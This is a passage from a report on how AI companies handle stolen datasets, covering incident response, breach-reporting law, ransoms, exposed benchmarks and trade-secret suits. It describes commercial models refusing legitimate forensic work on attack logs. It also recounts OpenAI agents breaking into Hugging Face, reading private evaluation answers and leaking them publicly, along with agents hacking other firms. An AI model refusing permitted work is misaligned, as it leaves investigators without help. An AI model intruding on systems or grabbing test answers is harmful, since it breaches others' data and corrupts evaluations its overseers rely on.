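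The first models Hugging Face tried refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safety filters on commercial models couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams fuller use of its models, and other companies could apply for such access before they need it. But a model on the company's own machines is still better for this job, because logs full of working keys shouldn't go to another supplier.

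noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Investigators found the rest after decoding the intruder's traffic. Replacing only the secrets found in the first search would have left the others in use, so it is safer to replace every secret that an affected machine could read, whether or not a scanner finds it in the logs.

In its first statement, Hugging Face mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By 27 July it could be more exact. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The intruder had also read records of search queries. Hugging Face used network logs to rule out bulk copying from the internal database the intruder had reached.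 The intruder had also gained the ability to change source code, so staff looked for unauthorised changes and compared the published packages with their expected hashes, and found nothing wrong.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. While stopping the intrusion, it recovered logs from a machine outside the company that the models had used as a base. Without those logs, its reconstruction of the intrusion would have been much less complete.

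### How much to shut down

A wide shutdown stops honest work too, so a company may be tempted to close only the account it knows about. Suppose that costs $50,000, while closing every system that touches the data costs $500,000. If the thief has another way in and would use it to do a further $5 million of damage, the narrow shutdown is cheaper only when the chance of this is below

(500,000 − 50,000) ÷ 5,000,000 = 9%.

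In the first hours after a theft, few investigators could say that a given system is very unlikely to be compromised. The company should therefore start by closing off all the systems around its most sensitive data, then reopen each one after investigators have checked its logs and found no sign of intrusion. Cursor disabled some features as a precaution after it suffered a theft.

A company can also apply some measures more widely than others. Hugging Face rebuilt only the machines the intruder had compromised, but it began replacing credentials well beyond those it knew the intruder had touched. This was sensible, because replacing an extra key usually takes minutes, whereas closing the whole site would have stopped its customers' work.

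Someone also needs the authority to act at any hour. After the July incident, OpenAI set a rule for the most severe alerts about its models' behaviour: responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). But a small dataset can be copied in full within 30 minutes, so the storage system should suspend an account's bulk reading as soon as the alarm goes off, and let a person restore it.

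### When to announce

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. It said it did not yet know whether customers' data was affected, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing the details. The announcement may also have helped to identify the source. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI hadn't known of its models' role before Hugging Face went public.

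Early statements often contain mistakes. OpenAI first said that its models had obtained the answers from Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, the later reconstruction found that access restrictions had kept the models out of the main database and that they had read a separate internal one instead. Hugging Face had to clarify that the breach affected a customer's application running on the cloud company Modal, not Modal itself.

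Those two mistakes made the damage sound worse than it was, which was embarrassing but put nobody at risk. Fireworks' first bulletin made the more dangerous mistake of understating the damage. It reported no evidence of access to datasets, so customers who believed it had less reason to act. When the facts are uncertain, a company should describe the widest loss that the evidence allows and narrow it later. If it says it has found no evidence of access, it should also say which logs it has checked and which it lacks.

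A company doesn't have to warn everyone at the same time. It can privately tell customers within hours that a key may have been stolen, and publish a statement once it knows which systems and dates are involved. Waiting is easier to defend when the people affected can't act on the news, or when police ask for a short delay to catch the thief.

### What a company has to report

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets the tightest common deadline for reporting a breach. *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* requires the organisation responsible for personal data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Weekends count, so a company that learns of a theft at six on Friday evening has until six on Monday evening. It can send what it knows and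 add details later. A supplier that handles the data on another company's behalf must tell that company without undue delay.

According to Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, the company must also tell the people affected directly if the risk to them is high, and it must keep a record of every breach, even one it needn't report. The law covers chat logs, contractors' files and any agent trace that contains personal details. Replacing names with pseudonyms doesn't remove the duty, though it may lower the risk.

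These rules may soon loosen. The European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and would require a report only when the risk is high. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) argues that the higher threshold may matter more than the extra day, since companies would no longer have to report some breaches. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the change isn't yet law and companies still have 72 hours.

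Every US state has its own data breach law. These laws generally apply when a thief gets a resident's name together with something on a fixed list, such as a social security number, a driving-licence number or bank account access details. Most of them exempt encrypted data if the thief didn't also get the key. California gives companies 30 days from discovery to tell the people affected, and Texas gives 60. Which laws apply depends on where the victims live, so one theft can require dozens of different notices. The fixed lists also cover chat logs poorly. A conversation that reveals someone's address and the reasons for their divorce may fall outside them, though its theft could do more harm than the theft of a licence number.

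Laws written for AI add little when a thief takes only a dataset. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The definition of a serious incident that DLA Piper (2025) quotes covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention stolen datasets. A large theft of private conversations might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but the theft of 10,000 physics questions would be hard to count as serious harm to property. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives the theft of model weights as an example of a reportable security breach but doesn't mention datasets.

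Experts disagree about where the reporting threshold lies. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI did disclose to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a different incident, known as RubyGems, and the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it could open formal investigations of both companies in December, with fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. Those investigations would concern agents that hacked other firms, not the theft of a developer's own data.

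California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", and laws in New York and Illinois define the term the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face incident met that description, and the ordinary theft of an expert dataset certainly wouldn't.

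| Law | Does it cover stolen chat logs? | Does it cover stolen expert tasks with no personal data? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Usually | No | 72 hours to the authority |
| California's breach law | Only if they contain listed details | No | 30 days to the people affected |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, if the theft is very serious | Almost certainly not | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | 15 days |

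A company that loses only expert tasks may therefore have no legal duty to tell any authority. Whether customers hear about the theft will usually depend on its contracts with them.

### Paying extortionists

A company that pays a gang to delete stolen files gets only a promise that nobody can check, unlike a company that buys a key to unlock its files and can test whether it works. When police seized the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency found data from victims who had already paid. PowerSchool, which makes software for American schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and saw a video that supposedly showed the deletion. Five months later, somebody was using the stolen data to extort individual school districts.

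If publication would cost a company $10 million and the gang wants $1 million, paying makes financial sense only if it lowers the chance of publication by at least ten percentage points. Paying also encourages the gang to make a second demand and funds further thefts, which this calculation leaves out.

Whether to pay a ransom also depends on the kind of data stolen. Paying for a stolen private test is pointless because the owner could never trust the test again and would have to replace it anyway. A gang that stole expert data may have sold a copy before sending its demand, and secret sales to rivals do more damage than a public threat. The case for paying is strongest for private conversations, since publishing them could do lasting harm to people who had no part in the decision. Even if the company paid, it would have to give those people the same warning as if it had refused.

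Payment can also be illegal. US sanctions law forbids payments to listed groups, and a company can face a penalty even if it didn't know whom it was paying. Paying doesn't remove the duty to report the theft. In 2016 Uber paid hackers $100,000 and disguised the payment as a reward for finding a security flaw. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

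A company that intends to refuse a ransom demand may still benefit from replying. It can ask for a sample as proof, then check the sample for seeded records and fingerprints. The exchange also gives it time to replace credentials and warn people before the gang publishes anything.

### What takedown requests achieve

A company that finds its data on an ordinary website can ask the host to remove it. In the United States, a host that promptly removes material after a proper copyright notice avoids liability for its users' copying, so most large hosts comply. The company must own the copyright, so if experts wrote the stolen tasks, their contracts must have transferred the copyright to the company. Privacy law can also provide grounds for removing personal data.

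Criminal forums ignore takedown requests, and removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta had copies removed from some well-known sites, but others continued to circulate through file-sharing networks. Some hosts publish the notices they receive, which can advertise the leak, so a notice should identify the file without describing why it is valuable.

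Before asking a host to remove the stolen dataset, the company should save the page, compute the file's hash and ask the host to preserve its download records. Those records may show who has a copy, and the host may delete them along with the file. Courts can order a thief or a buyer to stop using the data, but getting an order takes longer than sending a takedown notice.

Takedowns work best against accidental use of stolen data. Most researchers and web crawlers take whatever is easy to find, so removing a file from a popular site keeps it out of many later training sets. Speed matters most for test questions, because a single crawl can put them in a training set and make them unreliable for testing models trained on it.

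### Replacing an exposed test

During the July incident, OpenAI's models also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. When this happens, the test's owner has to assume that strangers and web crawlers may have a copy, even if the file was public only briefly. The owner may also find out later than everyone else involved, since, according to Schneier, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. A host that discovers such access should therefore tell the dataset's owner directly.

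The owner should first establish as precisely as possible when the data was exposed. A model whose training ended before that date can't have learned from the leak, so its scores remain valid if it couldn't look up the answers during the test. The owner should mark later scores as doubtful and discard the results of any test run in which a model searched for the answers.

How much the owner has to replace depends on what leaked. In ExploitGym, a model must retrieve a short string to show that it has broken into a program. If only the strings leaked, the owner can generate new ones in an afternoon. But a model that has trained on a worked solution can follow the same steps to retrieve the new string, so the owner has to replace any task whose solution leaked.

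ExploitGym has 898 tasks. A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and difficult hacking tasks are probably near the top of that range. Replacing all of ExploitGym's tasks would cost between $180,000 and $1.8 million. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident are the ones to replace first, because they can still distinguish between the strongest models. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $400,000.

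The unsolved tasks are also useful for the comparison of old and new questions described earlier. If a new model suddenly solves half of the 198 old tasks but only a tenth of equally hard replacements, it was probably trained on the solutions. Success on both sets would suggest that the model has become better at hacking.

A test owner who has kept a reserve of questions sealed can switch to it within days and write new ones afterwards. The owner should give the revised test a new version number so that nobody compares scores from the old and new versions. The owner should also send developers the hashes of the exposed files and a few distinctive phrases from them, so that developers who want honest scores can remove every copy from their training data.

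## Legal remedies against the thief and the buyer

Once a company knows who stole or bought its data, it can ask a court to stop them from using it and to make them pay. AI companies mostly rely on trade-secret law, because copyright protects the wording of an expert task but not the method it teaches, and a patent would require the company to publish what it wants to hide. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that such suits have become popular because of these limits and because companies compete so fiercely for engineers.

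### What makes a dataset a trade secret

Under the US statute, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also be valuable because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, such as doing the work themselves.

Unpublished expert tasks and private tests fit this definition well. A pretraining corpus consists mostly of public pages, but a company's filtered selection can still qualify because the law covers compilations. Chat logs are a weaker case, since the users wrote them and are free to repeat what they said. The company must also own or license the secret, so its contracts with experts matter here too. If a thief posts the dataset where anyone can find it, the thief remains liable, but the company may no longer be able to enforce the secret against others.

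The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses nearly the same test. EU law gives European companies a separate right in databases they have invested in, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that money spent creating data, rather than collecting it, doesn't count toward that investment. The right might cover a carefully checked collection of existing text, but probably not tasks that experts invented.

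### How weak access rules lose cases

Companies have lost cases despite security measures that seem reasonable. In *Negative v. McNamara*, a fashion company accused a former freelancer of taking customer data, designs and pricing plans. The company required more than a password to log in and ended people's access when they left. Mintz (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the claim in March 2025 because the company protected its alleged secrets no differently from its other confidential files. An AI company that stores expert data separately and lets only a few people access it has a good answer to that objection.

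Courts disagree about how much an owner must do to protect its secrets, including whether it needs signed confidentiality agreements. McGuireWoods' *Passwords Aren't Enough* concludes from another 2025 case, *Superb Motors v. Deo*, that technical controls may not be enough without them. Crowell & Moring's *No Employee NDA?* describes a case in which a company without a signed agreement could rely on restricted access, rules for devices and strict procedures for departing staff. In November 2025 a federal appeals court revived a suit that a lower court had dismissed for weak secrecy measures, according to IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies 'Reasonable Efforts' Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection*. A company can avoid a dispute over missing agreements by getting them signed.

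Deliberate sharing is harder to excuse. IP Update's *From confidential to careless* describes a man who lost his claim to a customer list because he intentionally shared it, unprotected, with another firm's employees. Scale AI would face a similar objection over any document it shared through a link anyone could open. Owners also remain responsible for data held by a supplier. Brooks Kushman cites a company that stored its secrets entirely in the cloud and still satisfied the court because it limited access and regularly audited its systems.

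### Emergency orders and the case against Xuechen Li

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, before either side has gathered much evidence. xAI obtained one against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its chatbot Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares the same day. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August certified in writing that he had returned everything.

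xAI found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that detects exfiltration. It says that Li had deleted logs and renamed and compressed the files, and that he admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. Li later let xAI's experts examine his accounts, but according to the complaint he left out the password to the most important one, which he had changed on the day xAI confronted him. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he is accused of stealing xAI's entire code base. The complaint lists training data among the company's secrets, but the case is mainly about technology, not a dataset.

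Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on 2 September. It gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, supply the passwords, return any papers and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He could not use, share or delete the information himself. The ban on deletion let investigators copy the evidence before removing the files.

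The order also barred Li from generative AI work at any competitor, and from discussing the subject with competitors' staff, until xAI confirmed that all its information had been deleted. Under the statute, a court can't stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job need evidence of threatened misuse, not just proof that the person knows secrets. A restriction that ends with deletion fits that rule better than a long ban. But this one let xAI decide when the restriction ended, so a slow examination could have kept Li from that work for months. Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports that, in a case brought by the software company Palantir, a New York court barred three former employees from using the company's confidential information but refused to enforce a broad ban on competing in AI.

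A criminal investigation can slow a civil case. In xAI's suit against Li, his lawyer objected that handing over devices might make him incriminate himself. Judge Lin let Li name the parts of the order he refused to obey and asked both sides for written arguments. Li denies wrongdoing, and the suit was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

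If a thief would probably ignore a court order or hide the data, a judge can send federal officers to seize it without warning. The owner has to show that the thief actually has the data, say where it is, and put up money in case the seizure turns out to be wrongful. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure suits cases like a memory stick in a former employee's desk, but it does little against an anonymous gang with copies in accounts nobody has found.

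### Scale AI's suit against Mercor

Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents, and that Mercor had hired him to win more work from one of Scale's large customers. Many of the documents concerned that customer (Claims Journal, 2025), so they were mainly about business strategy.

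Mercor said Ling had told it about old documents in a personal Google Drive, which it had never opened. It offered to have him destroy the documents. Gizmodo reports that Scale objected because this would destroy evidence. Scale wanted damages, the return of the documents, and an order forbidding Mercor to use them.

In April 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that, until the case ends, the defendants may not use, disclose or destroy data allegedly obtained when one company interviewed and then hired the other's employee. The description fits Scale's suit, but the published summary doesn't name the companies.

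### Damages and prosecution

A US court can award the owner's loss plus any gain to the thief that the loss doesn't already include, or it can instead set a reasonable royalty, the price of a licence. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. Suppose a company spends $5.1 million making 10,000 expert tasks, which it could sell to one developer for $20 million with exclusivity or $5 million without. After a theft, it can no longer promise exclusivity, so the price falls by $15 million.

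| Measure | Calculation | Damages | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss | $20 million − $5 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| Cost the thief avoided | 10,000 × $510 | $5.1 million | $15.3 million |
| Reasonable royalty | Price without exclusivity | $5 million | $15 million |

Courts don't always let an owner recover the costs a thief avoided by stealing. In 2023, a federal appeals court threw out a $285 million award for avoided costs in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, because TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and an injunction had already stopped Syntel from using them. In March 2026, the trial court upheld a new award for TriZetto's losses but greatly reduced the punitive damages, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). The owner of a stolen dataset should therefore keep evidence of what its exclusivity was worth, such as offers from customers.

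Under the statute, a company's contract with a worker, including a contractor, has to mention the law's protection for whistleblowers if it covers trade secrets. Otherwise the company can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that worker. The company has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

Prosecutors can seek up to 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret, and up to 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. The same penalties apply to someone who buys a secret knowing it was stolen. For ordinary trade-secret theft, a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. Sentences can be far shorter than the maximum. Linwei Ding, for example, got less than a year. Few individual thieves could pay $15 million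 in damages, so the money usually has to come from a company that used the data.

### Proving that a company used the data

xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had hired xAI's employees to get source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. xAI asked for six months to investigate, and she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

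The new complaint relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found no evidence that OpenAI had encouraged him to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking candidates about past work is routine, and she dismissed the suit permanently on 15 June, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. A company suing a rival that recruited its employee therefore needs evidence that the rival got the files, even when it has strong evidence that the employee took them.

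An owner can sometimes prove indirectly that a rival used stolen material. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former chief executive of using its source code to found a competitor. WeRide couldn't compare the two companies' code at that stage of the case, so its expert argued that nobody could have built the rival's system independently in the time available. The court accepted this reasoning when it granted a preliminary injunction in 2019, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The argument would be weaker for expert tasks, because a rival with enough money can buy similar ones within months.

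A watermark or membership test could supply the evidence that xAI lacked. An owner can run some of these tests before suing. Others require token probabilities from the developer's model, and if the case goes ahead, the court can order the developer to disclose these along with its training records. Before a jury could hear the results, a judge would have to decide whether the method is reliable enough, and would ask about its error rate and whether independent experts have checked it.

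The result also has to be weighed with the other evidence. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of models trained on the data and wrongly flags one innocent model in 1,000. If purchase records and the timing already suggest a 10 percent chance that a developer used the data, a positive result raises this to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 99%.

If the only reason for suspicion is that the developer is one of 1,000 that might have done it, the result is

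(0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 44%.

Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so an owner could win the first case and lose the second with the same test. Both figures depend on the error rate being right, and too few watermark experiments have been published to establish it for most commercial models. An owner could strengthen the result by giving its key to an independent expert before the test and having the expert test the suspect model alongside several innocent ones, without knowing which is the suspect.

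Training records may settle the question more directly. California requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish documentation about their training data, and a court refused xAI's request to suspend that law, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). A dishonest developer won't list a stolen dataset, but a false description could be used against it later. Destroying records is also risky. WilmerHale reports that in December 2025 a Delaware court penalised defendants who had destroyed logs showing who had access to alleged trade secrets.

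### What to do with the trained model

Returning stolen files doesn't undo any training already done on them, but a court can also bar the use of AI systems trained on the data. In *Capconvert v. Brown* (2026), Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of using its confidential information to develop machine learning models for a competing company. The restraining order barred Brown and his company from using any bot "developed, trained, or prompted" with that information, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The court followed it with a preliminary injunction in May, as *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026) reports.

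Capconvert's expert found that Brown's AI assistants still had access to Capconvert's data after the first order. Brown admitted that the assistants had used the data but said he had told them to stop. In July a magistrate judge found that he had violated the order anyway, because he was responsible for not running them at all. An order worded this broadly gives an owner much more than the return of its files, but it is easier to impose on a small company's tools than on a model that millions of people use.

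The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. It issued similar orders against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition. The government has since become more reluctant to restrict AI. In its July 2025 action plan, it told the FTC to review orders that burden AI development, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled one against the writing service Rytr, though that order hadn't required Rytr to delete a model.

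A private company can't sue under the FTC's statute. It could cite the FTC's deletion orders to show that deletion is practical, but the models covered by those orders cost far less to replace than a leading language model. EU privacy regulators agreed in December 2024 that they could, as a last resort, order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully on personal data. That could apply to a model trained on stolen chat logs, but not to one trained on stolen physics questions.

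A developer may offer to make the model "unlearn" the data instead. A common method trains the model to give the stolen text a lower probability, and trains it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This can stop the model from reciting the text, but the model may keep the skill that the tasks taught, which is the owner's main loss. Unlearning can also be incomplete and easy to reverse. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, the figure rose to 83 percent, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it.

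Unlearning could also remove the watermark but leave the benefit of the stolen data, so passing a watermark test afterwards is weak evidence that the benefit is gone. Retraining without the stolen data is much more reliable, and it may cost less than training the whole model again. Developers usually add expert tasks late in training. If the early stages cost $100 million and the later ones $10 million, a developer that saved a copy in between can repeat only the later stages for $10 million. An independent expert should check that the developer saved the copy before training on the stolen data. The order also has to cover other models trained on the tainted model's answers, or the developer could use those answers to pass the skill to another model before deleting the tainted one.

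Where even this would be excessive, a court can ban use of the model for the amount of time the theft saved its developer. If buying comparable tasks honestly would have taken six months, a six-month ban removes much of the advantage without destroying work unrelated to the theft.

### Buyers who didn't know and buyers abroad

A buyer who had no reason to suspect a theft has not broken US trade-secret law, but using the data after learning it was stolen can be unlawful. An owner should therefore notify suspected buyers and tell them how to recognise the data. A buyer may also have had reason to know of the theft from the start, for example if a broker offered tasks for a small fraction of their cost and couldn't say who wrote them.

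An honest buyer may have spent millions on training before learning that the dataset was stolen. In exceptional cases, a US court can let the buyer keep using the trade secret in return for a royalty. The EU directive allows something similar for a buyer who acted in good faith, if a ban would cause the buyer disproportionate harm and money would reasonably compensate the owner. This is fair to the buyer, but it means the owner is no longer the only one using the data.

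US law also applies to foreign companies if someone committed part of the offence in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's stolen source code. The court allowed damages for sales outside the United States because Hytera had marketed the products at American trade shows. Copying a dataset from a server in California might also satisfy the rule, though a buyer could argue that it had no part in the copying.

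A judgment is of little use if the buyer has no money, customers or staff where it can be enforced. The US can block imports of physical goods made with stolen secrets, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency responsible has no power over digital files sent from abroad, so it couldn't stop a foreign developer from offering a model online. The owner can still ask for sanctions, or sue customers of American cloud companies who knowingly resell the model. A court order is unlikely to recover much from a developer that operates entirely abroad and publishes its weights for anyone to download.

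### Claims by people whose details were stolen

People whose details were in the data usually sue the company that lost it, as Mercor's contractors did, because the thief is anonymous or has no money. In US federal courts, they have to show concrete harm. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a mere risk of future harm isn't enough to claim damages, so people whose stolen data hasn't yet been misused may find it hard to sue for them.

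Some state laws let people recover money without proving a financial loss. California allows roughly $100 to $800 per person if a company's poor security let someone steal certain kinds of unencrypted information. Illinois allows $1,000 or $5,000 for the unlawful collection of biometric data, such as a scan of someone's face. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can justify compensation. In a 2024 case involving Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of data.

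These claims can conflict with the company's own suit against the thief. To protect its trade secrets, the company has to argue that its security was reasonable, while the people affected argue that it wasn't. Both sides will want the same access lists, audits and supplier contracts as evidence. The law doesn't require perfect security in either case, so a company with good records can defend itself against these claims and still pursue the thief.
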